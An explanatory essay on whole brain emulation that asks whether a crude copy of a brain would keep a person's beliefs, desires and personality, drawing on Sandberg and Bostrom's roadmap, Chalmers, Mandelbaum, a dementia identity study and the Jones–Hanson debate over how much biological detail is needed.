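# Fidelity in brain emulation: whether a crude copy would keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality

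## What brain emulation is and what fidelity means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which should behave essentially as the original brain would have. People often call this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, is the starting point for most later work, and its definitions are still the usual ones.

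Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original brain in its workings, activity and behaviour. It comes in degrees. The difficult cases are in the middle, where an emulation is good enough to think and talk but may not share the original person's desires or beliefs.

### The parts of a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which are cells that carry electrical signals. Each collects signals from other neurons. When enough arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre, called the axon, towards the neurons at the other end.

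A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, which is the size of the electrical response a given signal produces in the receiving cell. Their strengths change with experience. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for days or longer, and neuroscientists think the lasting ones underlie learning and memory.

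Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter the responses of many neurons rather than only passing a signal across one synapse. They affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected the list to grow.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The largest so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but it leaves out most of the chemistry because the electron microscopes used for nearly all these maps reveal little about molecules. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons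 and colleagues, 2025), they don't show which transmitter a neuron uses, which receptors sit at a synapse, or how the ion channels (the pores that let electrical current through a cell's membrane) are distributed. Synaptic strength and a neuron's readiness to fire both depend on these molecular details.

### Scan, translate, run

The standard proposal begins with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, stain it, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every section under an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on destructive scanning because it is technically the simplest approach. Scanning a living brain in the same detail looks much harder.

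Dead tissue keeps its structure but loses its activity. Anything the brain held only as a pattern of firing, such as a telephone number read a moment earlier, would be lost, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have amnesia for the time closest to the scan. Longer-lasting memories and traits should survive this loss. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops for a while. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) points out that the procedure has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, and avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold give similar evidence. So something in the resting tissue must hold a person's memories and character, though this does not show that a microscope can see it.

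Translation turns the images into a model. Software aligns the sections, removes noise, follows each cell's membrane from one section to the next, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. An axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth, so even rare mistakes matter, because a single one can cut a neuron in half or join it to the wrong neuron. Researchers must then estimate how each part behaves, such as how strong a synapse is or how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. The result is a list of parts and equations for how the state of each part changes over time. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), compares a digital neuron to a formula and estimates that even one with only a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers.

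Under this plan, researchers don't need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a complete database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they influence one another, would be enough for the large-scale behaviour to emerge. They concede, however, that without some theory of what the parts do, researchers cannot tell which data matter.

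To run the model, a computer repeatedly applies the equations to calculate the brain's next state from its present one. The brain model also needs a body and an environment. People deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, and an emulated person presumably would too. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore add a body simulator, which turns the brain's outgoing signals into movements and sends back sensations and some of the body's chemistry, and an environment simulator, which supplies the surroundings. A robot body could replace both. The body also matters because some of what a person has learned is stored outside the brain, including in the spinal cord. An emulated brain attached to somebody else's spinal cord might spend months of subjective time in something like rehabilitation, more or less paralysed at first.

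Zanichelli and colleagues add a step before the scan, in which they record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. They want to use these recordings to set the numbers that anatomy leaves open and to check the finished model against the real brain. The step is sensible, but it poses a problem for copying a particular person, because no method can record every neuron in a brain of human size. Schons, who led the 2025 project, therefore expects modellers to pool data from many individuals and the first emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving".

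### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description, and the outward behaviour follows from them.

The term "emulation" comes from computing. A Commodore 64 emulator reproduces the instruction set and timing of that 1980s home computer well enough to run its original software unaltered. It can respond to new input, whereas a film of someone playing a Commodore 64 game can only show the moves that player made. The emulator does not need to model the electrons in the old chips. It is easy to say which properties must be reproduced for a computer but very hard for a brain, and the answer determines how much biological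 detail a copy needs.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let *x*(*t*) be the complete state of the original system at time *t*, let *I* be its input and *O* its output. One rule, *f*, produces the next state, and another, *g*, produces the output:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

The model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. It emulates the original if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling is needed because a computer stores a voltage as a string of digits, which is harmless as long as each voltage has its own string. Requiring *F* to equal *f* rules out a model that works quite differently inside and gets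 the right outputs through a clever output rule *G*.

Taken strictly, this definition probably excludes every possible model of a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently. Three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, so a whole brain very likely contains it. But the brain's own noise also constantly alters its course, and people still think coherently and remain recognisably themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation will still diverge from what the original would have done, but only in the way that the original's behaviour would have diverged under slightly different noise. For example, it might order tea on a day when the person would have had coffee, but if it gave up hot drinks altogether, that would need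 an explanation.

Sandberg and Bostrom say only that such a standard "may be possible to define", and it has a difficulty that matters a good deal for personality. Noise is random and partly cancels out, whereas errors in a model may all be in the same direction. If each synapse on a neuron with 10,000 synapses is off by an independent random amount, the total error is only about 100 times the typical error at one synapse, because random errors add up with the square root of their number. But if every synapse is too strong by just a tenth of that typical error, nothing cancels, and the total is 1,000 times the typical error, ten times worse than the noise. A model could therefore pass the test at each synapse and still fail it for the neuron, unless something else in the system corrected the bias. Leaving out a neuromodulator, or getting its level wrong, could easily produce this kind of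 error.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can learn the writer's style and opinions and reproduce them convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, since a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation, they say, would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. This is slightly too simple, because real people often misremember their childhoods, and a faithful emulation should misremember them in the same way. The two would still differ, because the emulation's mistakes would have the same causes as the person's own, while the diary model's would come from what diarists in general tend to write.

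A badly built emulation might sound less like the diarist than the language model does. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish whether something is an emulation from how faithful it is, and they treat the second as a matter of measurement.

Lifelike behaviour can also make a model seem more faithful than it is. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding under the control of a model based on a real fly connectome. The company eventually wants to simulate a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its chief executive appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the walking and grooming were routines programmed into the virtual body, which the brain model merely switched on. The foundation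 argued that even a random signal could be made to look like a fly with such a body. Its test for an upload includes whether the model carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual.

People also disagree about whether an emulation would have experiences. *Biostasis* (2024), a research roadmap on preserving people for possible revival, describes one camp that thinks the right computation would be enough and another that thinks the hardware itself would need the brain's pattern of physical causes. Beliefs, desires and personality show up in what a person says and does, so we can ask whether an emulation would keep them without first settling that dispute.

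### Beliefs, desires and personality

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the shop shuts at six or that a brother can't be trusted with money. A desire is a pull towards some outcome, from having a glass of water to one's children being happy. Personality is the lasting pattern in how someone feels, thinks and acts, such as being quick to anger or slow to make friends. The three overlap, but they may depend on different features of the brain to different degrees, so a copy could keep one and lose another.

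Beliefs look like the best candidates for copying. People learn most of them, and presumably store them much as they store other long-term memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. A scan shows the pattern of connections best. Synaptic strengths are harder to determine, and the neuroscientists did not clearly agree on which specific physical features matter, so the survey offers encouragement about where to look but little more.

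A crude copy is less likely to preserve a person's desires than their beliefs. Some desires are learned, as beliefs are. Others depend on the state of the body and on neuromodulators, which a structural scan largely misses. Hunger and thirst, for example, arise when chemical signals from the body reach the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably has to include all the modulatory interactions. If it got them wrong, the copy might remember having loved playing the piano but have no desire to play. This is conjecture, since nobody has built anything that could test it.

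Effects on personality are harder to predict. Personality probably does not depend on any small set of synapses, so scattered damage might harm it less than it would harm a particular memory. But a small error in the same direction across the whole brain could make a calm person anxious without erasing anything they know.

Emulation research could also contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and their learning rules, they might have a general learning system for AI.

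One remaining question is how closely a model has to match a brain to keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality, and what a cruder model would be like. Another is whether work on emulation would produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of anyone.

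## Deciding what has to be preserved

How closely a model must match a brain depends on what people want from it. A pharmacologist testing sedatives might be content with an emulation that sleeps and wakes as a human brain does, but someone who hopes to outlive their body needs much more. Sandberg and Bostrom set out nine standards of success, from an inventory of parts to the survival of the person.

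| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A database that matches the scan to the parts list, object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with much of a brain's basic activity, such as sleep and waking |
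| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job, and win acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
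| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original person, or a continuer in whom that person survives |

Sandberg and Bostrom count levels 1a, 1b and 2 only as useful milestones, not as emulations. They included 6a, 6b and 6c for completeness but concentrated on the other levels, because they considered these three poorly understood and hard to define in measurable terms. An exact material copy of the brain would apparently meet every standard except possibly 6c. Any less exact copy leaves something out, and whether that matters depends on the level.

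### From a human to a particular human

A level 4 emulation would presumably have tastes and a temperament, but not those of anyone who had ever lived. A level 5 emulation is supposed to be a particular person, but the requirements for level 5 are weaker than they look.

The comparison with other brains requires the emulation's activity to be closer to the original's than to anyone else's, but it sets no limit on how far away it may be. Suppose we could plot each brain's activity as a point in a space of many dimensions, with similar brains close together. Anna and Ben are one unit apart. An error moves Anna's emulation ten units away from her in a direction in which humans do not vary, and so at right angles to the line between her and Ben. The emulation is then 10 units from Anna and, by Pythagoras, √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, from Ben. It passes as an emulation of Anna although it is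 ten times further from her than Ben is. However large an error in such a direction is, the emulation remains closer to Anna than to any other human. Omitting a neuromodulator that every human brain contains might produce an error of roughly this kind.

The other requirement is that most memories and skills survive. It does not specify which ones, and it does not cover values, desires or temperament. Sandberg and Bostrom also list correct internal and behavioural responses at this level, which could be read generously to include desires and temperament, but they do not specify how correct the responses must be. For an emulated animal, they suggest that people should be able to recognise it as the particular animal they knew. This informal test may be better, because a dog's owner would probably notice a change of temper sooner than a lapse of memory.

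Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that even a replica of a specific person's mind would develop differently from the original over time. He is probably right, but the original person would also have developed differently if they had lived through a different year, so divergence alone doesn't show that the copy is bad.

### Good enough for the job

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises his view that emulation might produce either a close copy of the person or a cruder one. A high-fidelity emulation keeps the person's knowledge, skills, dispositions and values. A generic emulation can learn as humans do but lacks any particular adult's memories and skills. A distorted emulation can do much of the original's mental work, but its dispositions differ from the original's and may not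 be human at all.

A generic emulation corresponds roughly to level 4. A high-fidelity one must meet a stricter standard than level 5, because it must keep values and dispositions too. The distorted emulation doesn't correspond to any single level. It might remember enough to reach level 5 and work well enough to reach 6a, yet fail level 4 because parts of its behaviour are not human. A model could therefore reach one level without meeting the one below it. Sandberg and Bostrom say they don't know how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another or how far levels 4 and 5 would guarantee them.

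They also call 6a "person emulation", although they had earlier defined a person emulation as one that emulates a particular mind. An emulation could meet 6a without doing that. Imagine that a firm emulates its best tax adviser. The emulation knows the law, remembers the clients and drafts the same careful letters, and after a month her colleagues treat it as one of them. But the adviser used to turn away clients who wanted help with fraud, and she worked mainly so that her daughter could study. The emulation does neither. The firm may not find out until a dishonest client turns up, because routine tax work seldom tests anyone's values.

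In the limiting case of 6a, people who knew the adviser well could not tell her replies from the emulation's. This standard is much harder to meet than holding down a job, though it still depends on what those people think to ask. An employer may see no reason to pay for it, and might even prefer the copy that keeps the dishonest clients.

### What it takes to keep a belief, a desire or a trait

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, which affects what a copy must contain. On a dispositional account, believing that your brother won't repay a loan means tending to act, speak and feel in certain ways. You refuse to lend him money, warn your sister, and are surprised when he pays somebody back. An emulation has the belief if it has enough of these tendencies, however it works inside. A belief can also survive in part, because an emulation may have some of these tendencies and lack others.

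On a representational account, a belief is something the brain stores, perhaps like a sentence in the brain's own code. The rest of the mind uses this stored item as a premise in reasoning and a guide to action. Copying the belief therefore requires copying both the item and the machinery that uses it.

Two faulty emulations show the difference. One contains a perfect copy of the stored item about your brother but never retrieves it, so it lends him the money. The other stores nothing about his debts, but its builders adjusted it to match recordings of your behaviour, so it refuses him. On the dispositional account, the first lacks the belief and the second has at least part of it. On the representational account, the second lacks the belief, while the first has the belief's content but doesn't use it in the normal way.

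Desires are harder to keep on either account. On the dispositional account, wanting your children to be happy means tending to do what you think will make them happy, and being glad when they are. But desires compete, so a copy that wanted all the same things as the person, but with different relative strengths, would make different choices. On the representational account, the brain stores a description of the outcome, and something else makes that outcome a goal instead of an idle thought. If only the description survives, the result is like the copy that remembers loving the piano but has no desire to play.

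Personality traits seem to be dispositions whichever account one prefers, since hardly anyone thinks a stored sentence makes a person quick to anger. A quick temper may come partly from beliefs, such as the belief that other people are rude on purpose, and partly from how strongly the brain and body react to a slight. A copy could keep the beliefs but react differently.

An emulation with the right beliefs but the wrong desires would still behave differently from the original person in a great many situations. For example, someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will hurry only if they want something from it.

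### Whether a wiring diagram could have a psychology

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, takes this dependence much further. He argues that a copy of only the brain's wiring might have no desires, and therefore no beliefs.

A connectome omits neuromodulators, as well as hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, which help to predict aggression. Neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off, and in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connection in the brain. Two brains with identical wiring can therefore be in quite different psychological states.

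Mandelbaum also questions whether a copy would have any motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and if the feeling depends on chemistry that the copy lacks, the copy may not want anything. Many philosophers think a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action, so a copy without desires might have no beliefs either. Mandelbaum adds that evidence against our beliefs hurts, which some philosophers regard as a defining feature of belief. On their view, a copy that could not be hurt would have no beliefs. Such uploads would be "giant calculators", and nobody would know how to motivate them. Mandelbaum suggests that even if the copy did have a mind, it might be "a sickly sloth" although the original had been full of energy.

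Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. The evidence from drugs is good, but it concerns a person's state at a given moment. It does not show where the brain keeps the lasting difference between a calm person and an anxious one, and some of that difference may well be in the wiring. The step from missing feelings to missing desires is more doubtful, and Mandelbaum puts it tentatively. Most importantly, his argument is about a model with no chemistry at all. Modellers who could not measure a particular person's dopamine system would more likely fill in typical values than leave dopamine out. Their emulation could then have moods, desires and beliefs, but it would be a distorted copy of the person, because the strength of its desires would come partly from those typical values.

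Functionalists have a more general reply. They think a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, so a machine could have beliefs if its parts interacted in the right way. They can accept Mandelbaum's evidence about neuromodulators and add neuromodulators to the model. Chalmers (2014) takes this approach in *Mind Uploading*, defining a perfect upload as one in which each neuron has a computational element that reproduces its input and output, and other elements do the same for anything smaller than a neuron, or outside the neurons, that turns out to be relevant.

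Sandberg and Bostrom did not propose copying the wiring alone. The participants in their 2007 workshop mostly favoured three levels of biological detail. All three go beyond a wiring map, and two include the state of neuromodulation.

Mandelbaum anticipates this reply, which he calls "subneural functionalism". He thinks it destroys the main attraction of brain emulation, that researchers could copy a brain without understanding all of it. He is right that the chemistry would require far more data. But the plan always required researchers to understand the parts and how they interact, and dopamine receptors only add more parts. His worst case, in which a copy has to match the brain molecule for molecule, does not follow either, because the concentrations of a few hundred chemicals might be enough.

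Mandelbaum has another objection that more data would not answer. On what he calls the biological theory of consciousness, only the particular machinery of living brains produces experience. If so, a computer could track every dopamine molecule and still feel nothing. Anyone who thinks desires have to be felt would then conclude that the computer had none. Mandelbaum doesn't claim the theory is true, only that nobody has ruled it out.

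Chalmers argues against the view that experience depends on biology by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the fully electronic system has no experience, then either experience vanished all at once when the surgeons swapped one tiny part, or it faded while the person went on insisting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds the first possibility extremely unlikely. He also finds the second implausible, because it would mean that someone could function perfectly well while being badly mistaken about their own experience. He concludes that experience would most probably remain. Someone who holds the biological view can still accept that experience would fade. The argument also depends on the parts being perfect. Crude parts would change the person's behaviour, so it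 would not be odd if their feelings changed too.

### Surviving to some degree

Even a perfect, conscious copy might not be the original person. Chalmers points out that an identical twin who matched him molecule for molecule would be a different person, and that if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

He gives an argument on each side. In one, a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and produces a digital Dave. The biological Dave still has his house and his friends, so it seems natural to call the digital one a copy. But if the digital Dave isn't Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original would turn him into Dave.

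Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with perfect electronic equivalents. After 100 months his brain is entirely electronic. No single month seems to be the one in which he died, so it seems he survived. If he can survive the change over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours or a few seconds, and then it is hard to see why an instant replacement would kill him.

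The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must be unsound. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload and considers gradual replacement the safest method. The standard proposal for emulation, however, is destructive and not gradual.

Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about teletransportation, an imaginary process that destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. Among those who thought personal identity was psychological, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who thought it was biological. The survey did not include a question about uploading.

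Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers's discussion, thought people worry too much about identity. He held that what matters is whether the right psychological relations hold between the earlier person and the later one. One of these is connectedness, which means direct links such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or still having the same desire. Another is continuity, a chain of overlapping links with enough of them from each day to the next. Connectedness comes in degrees. A woman of sixty has many direct links to herself last week and rather few to herself at six, although the chain between them never broke.

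If the replacement parts were crude, one of these two relations could hold while the other weakened. Suppose that each month's replacement of 1% of Dave's brain destroys, at random, 1% of the psychological links he still has. Each month he is almost entirely connected to the Dave of the month before, so the chain holds. But after 100 months only 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original links remain, or about 37%. An emulation made from a scan would lose any missing links in a single step, with no intermediate Daves to form a chain, so only the remaining direct links could count in its favour.

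Chalmers mentions that one could resist the argument from gradual replacement by saying that survival comes in degrees, but he finds this counterintuitive. He has a point when the replacement parts are perfect, since Dave loses nothing psychological as his brain is replaced. But degrees of survival seem the natural way to describe a crude emulation. If a copy has most of a man's beliefs, half his desires and someone else's temper, it would be odd to insist that he has either wholly survived or wholly died.

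### What relatives notice

We can't learn how much each psychological link matters by counting links. Dementia offers some evidence, because it destroys some parts of a person's psychology while leaving others in place.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people, mostly spouses or partners, through online support groups for the friends and families of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often damages moral behaviour, making people dishonest, tactless or cold. Alzheimer's disease (114) typically damages memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58), mainly affects movement, so it served as the comparison.

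The respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 traits most related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, to measure moral change. They used the 15 least related to it, such as creativity, humour and energy, to measure what they called personality. Four questions concerned identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average rating was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases impaired daily life to about the same extent, so their overall severity does not explain the difference.

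Strohminger and Nichols then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of change contributed when the others stayed constant. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Difficulty with language had a coefficient of 0.15. Amnesia, depression and change in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

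This suggests that some traits count for far more than others. It does not show that personality is unimportant, because honesty and compassion are ordinarily considered part of someone's personality. The result for memory is less clear than it first appears. In a separate model of the Alzheimer's patients, the coefficient for amnesia was 0.28, more than half the 0.52 for moral change. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but with only 114 patients the study could have missed a real effect. And since the same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, a wife who felt she was living with a stranger may have rated her husband as less loyal as a result.

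Even so, the study raises a problem for level 5. An emulation could meet level 5 by keeping most of a man's memories and skills, and his wife might still say that he was gone. She might more readily accept an emulation that had lost years of memories but kept his kindness and honesty.

She might also be harder to convince than the wives in the study. They could see that the patient had the same face and voice as before, and they had watched him change over several years, so they knew who he was however much he had forgotten. An emulation would arrive all at once, without his body, and its memories might be her main reason for thinking it had anything to do with him.

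## Choosing how much biological detail to copy

Anyone who wants an emulation to preserve a man's kindness as well as his memories must decide which physical details of his brain to model. The model could track whole brain regions, single neurons, the chemicals inside each neuron or every molecule. More detail requires more computing power and measurements, but too little may leave out whatever made him kind.

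### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, a neuroscientist, brought a list of levels of detail to the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. The levels run from 1, the coarsest, to 11, the finest. They don't correspond to the nine standards of success, so a model at detail level 4 won't necessarily reach success level 4.

Levels 1 to 3 contain no individual neurons. A level 1 model consists of modules that process information like classic AI, so its builders would already have to know how the person's mind works. Level 2 adds roughly 100,000 brain regions, joined by connections that are the same in every human. Level 3 adds populations of neurons and the connections between them, but tracks only the average activity of each population. The roadmap's figures are 100 million populations and 100 billion neurons, so each average covers about a thousand cells.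 If a memory depended on particular synapses within one of those populations, the model would lose it.

Level 4 is the spiking neural network, in which every neuron fires separately and every synapse has its own changing state. The neuron model of this kind that requires the least computation is leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raise a single number, the voltage, which drains away over time. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. The model leaves out the neuron's shape, so a synapse next to the cell body works in the same way as one at the tip of a distant branch.

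Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into compartments, short stretches of the cell with their own voltages, so a signal can now build up in one branch without reaching the others. It also adds ion channels, currents, ion concentrations and the state of neuromodulation. The standard equations for ion channels take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond even for a neuron with one compartment. Some models have thousands of compartments, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations.

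Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment, so the model can show a chemical running low or building up. This level still leaves out the proteins that make and remove these chemicals, so modellers have to enter the proteins' effects as fixed numbers.

Level 7 adds the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes, through which a cell slowly rebuilds itself. Level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, which are assemblies of several proteins, and level 9 adds where these complexes are in the cell. Level 10 adds individual molecules and their random movements, and level 11 adds the quantum interactions within and between molecules.

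Nobody could run a brain at level 10 with anything like present methods. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to open. They consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron at this level for any useful length of time. Such simulations can still show how a channel works, which helps modellers set the parameters of a coarser model.

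Coarse levels of emulation need little computing power, but they require a great deal of understanding, because somebody has to work out what each region or module does. At the fine levels, the physics is simpler but the amount of data is enormous.

Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll of workshop participants on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, with a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, but that later ones could use mostly levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought level 4 was the least that could capture what is specific to one brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to include everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and adapting proteins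 contribute. Others wanted at least level 5 to capture an individual's properties.

This is weak evidence. The thirteen participants Sandberg and Bostrom thank by name included philosophers and an economist, and none of them had an emulation to test. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the necessary level of detail an open empirical question. The order of the list may still bear on desires and temperament, because neuromodulation first appears at level 5. A level 4 model might therefore keep many of a person's memories but lack the chemistry behind their moods.

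### Scale separation

A coarse model can be faithful only if the details it omits don't matter individually. A system has scale separation when someone can predict its large-scale behaviour without modelling smaller-scale details. In a laser, for example, vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, and the light grows and fades in patterns called modes. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without simulating any atoms. Computers also have scale separation, so a Commodore 64 emulator can work with bits without modelling electrons.

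Sandberg and Bostrom say that large-scale prediction of turbulence is impossible without simulating the entire small scale. This is slightly too strong, since engineers can estimate the average drag on a wing without following every eddy. But they can't predict where a particular eddy will be much later. The brain might be similar. A coarse model might get the averages right and produce normal human sleep, speech and learning, but lose individual details and so get one person's choices wrong.

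In the formal definition of emulation, a rule *f* gives the brain's next state from its present state *x* and its input *I*. Now let *x* stand for only the coarse details and *y* for everything the model omits. With scale separation, the effect of *y* on the coarse details is negligible or follows from *x*, so a rule *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) still exists and modellers can try to copy it. Without scale separation, two brains with the same *x* and *I* but different *y* can have different next coarse states, so no such rule exists and the model can at best be a simulation. Modellers would then have to add finer detail, down to single molecules if no higher level had scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling single molecules would take 10⁴³ operations per second, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible in that case.

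They suggest several levels at which an emulation might leave out finer detail. It might use a simple rule for a synapse's effects instead of simulating the synapse's chemistry, or track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that an emulation could model the activity of small columns of neurons instead of the neurons themselves.

A modeller can calculate when concentrations would be good enough. Suppose a patch of membrane has *n* ion channels, each of which opens and closes independently and is open half the time. The number of open channels typically fluctuates by 1/√*n* of its average. With 10,000 channels this is 1%, which a modeller can probably ignore. With 100 it is 10%, which may decide whether a neuron fires. If only the amount of noise matters, the modeller can still add random noise of the right size without following each channel.

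Some evidence suggests that single neurons matter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. The result counts against levels 1 to 3, but it does not show whether anything smaller than a neuron also matters.

Researchers could learn more about how much detail an emulation needs by modelling the same piece of brain at several levels and comparing each model with the living tissue. If a coarse model reproduces what the tissue computes, finer detail can be left out, at least for that piece, and an even coarser model might also work. They would have to repeat the test in other regions, because a simplification that works for the retina might fail for the hypothalamus.

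### Jones's case for molecules

The physicist Richard Jones doubts that a brain emulation could work at any level of detail coarser than molecules. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two processors are identical atom by atom, but engineers can predict what a processor will do before anyone has made it, because they designed its circuit elements to have clear thresholds and to work the same way despite small differences in their atoms. Nobody designed the brain, and Jones sees no reason why it should have a "digital abstraction layer". The brain's activity also keeps altering its own hardware by changing synapses.

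Jones then argues that molecules do the brain's basic processing. An ion channel opens because a protein changes shape when the voltage changes. Other proteins change shape to release or detect neurotransmitters, or to strengthen synapses. He cites a 1995 paper by Dennis Bray, which pointed out that a protein can act as a logic gate because other molecules can switch it on or off by binding to it. An amoeba has no neurons but uses this kind of molecular machinery to behave purposefully, and neurons inherited it. Jones concludes that a true simulation of a brain would have to run at the molecular scale, which no foreseeable computer could do. He is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded, but less certain that nobody ever will be.

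Freethought Blogs' *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) goes further, arguing that technicians would have to freeze the brain in an instant and record the position and state of every molecule. Patients who keep their memories and personalities after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest are evidence against this.

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 2007 workshop, answered Jones in the Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" are emulations). He says that evolution designs things too, and has divided bodies into organs and cells into parts with separate functions. Hardware that changes with the information it processes is not mysterious either, he argues, because engineers already make chips with reprogrammable circuits. Hanson thinks Jones's argument would apply equally to lungs and ears, which also consist of molecules, yet doctors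 can replace some of their functions without copying any molecules. About 200,000 people had artificial ears when he first used the example in 2011.

The ear is a poor example, though. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, had already pointed out that nobody made artificial ears by scanning natural ones. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and built a device that does this in its own way. An artificial ear is a simulation of an ear, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Nobody has a comparable specification for a brain, let alone for one person's brain.

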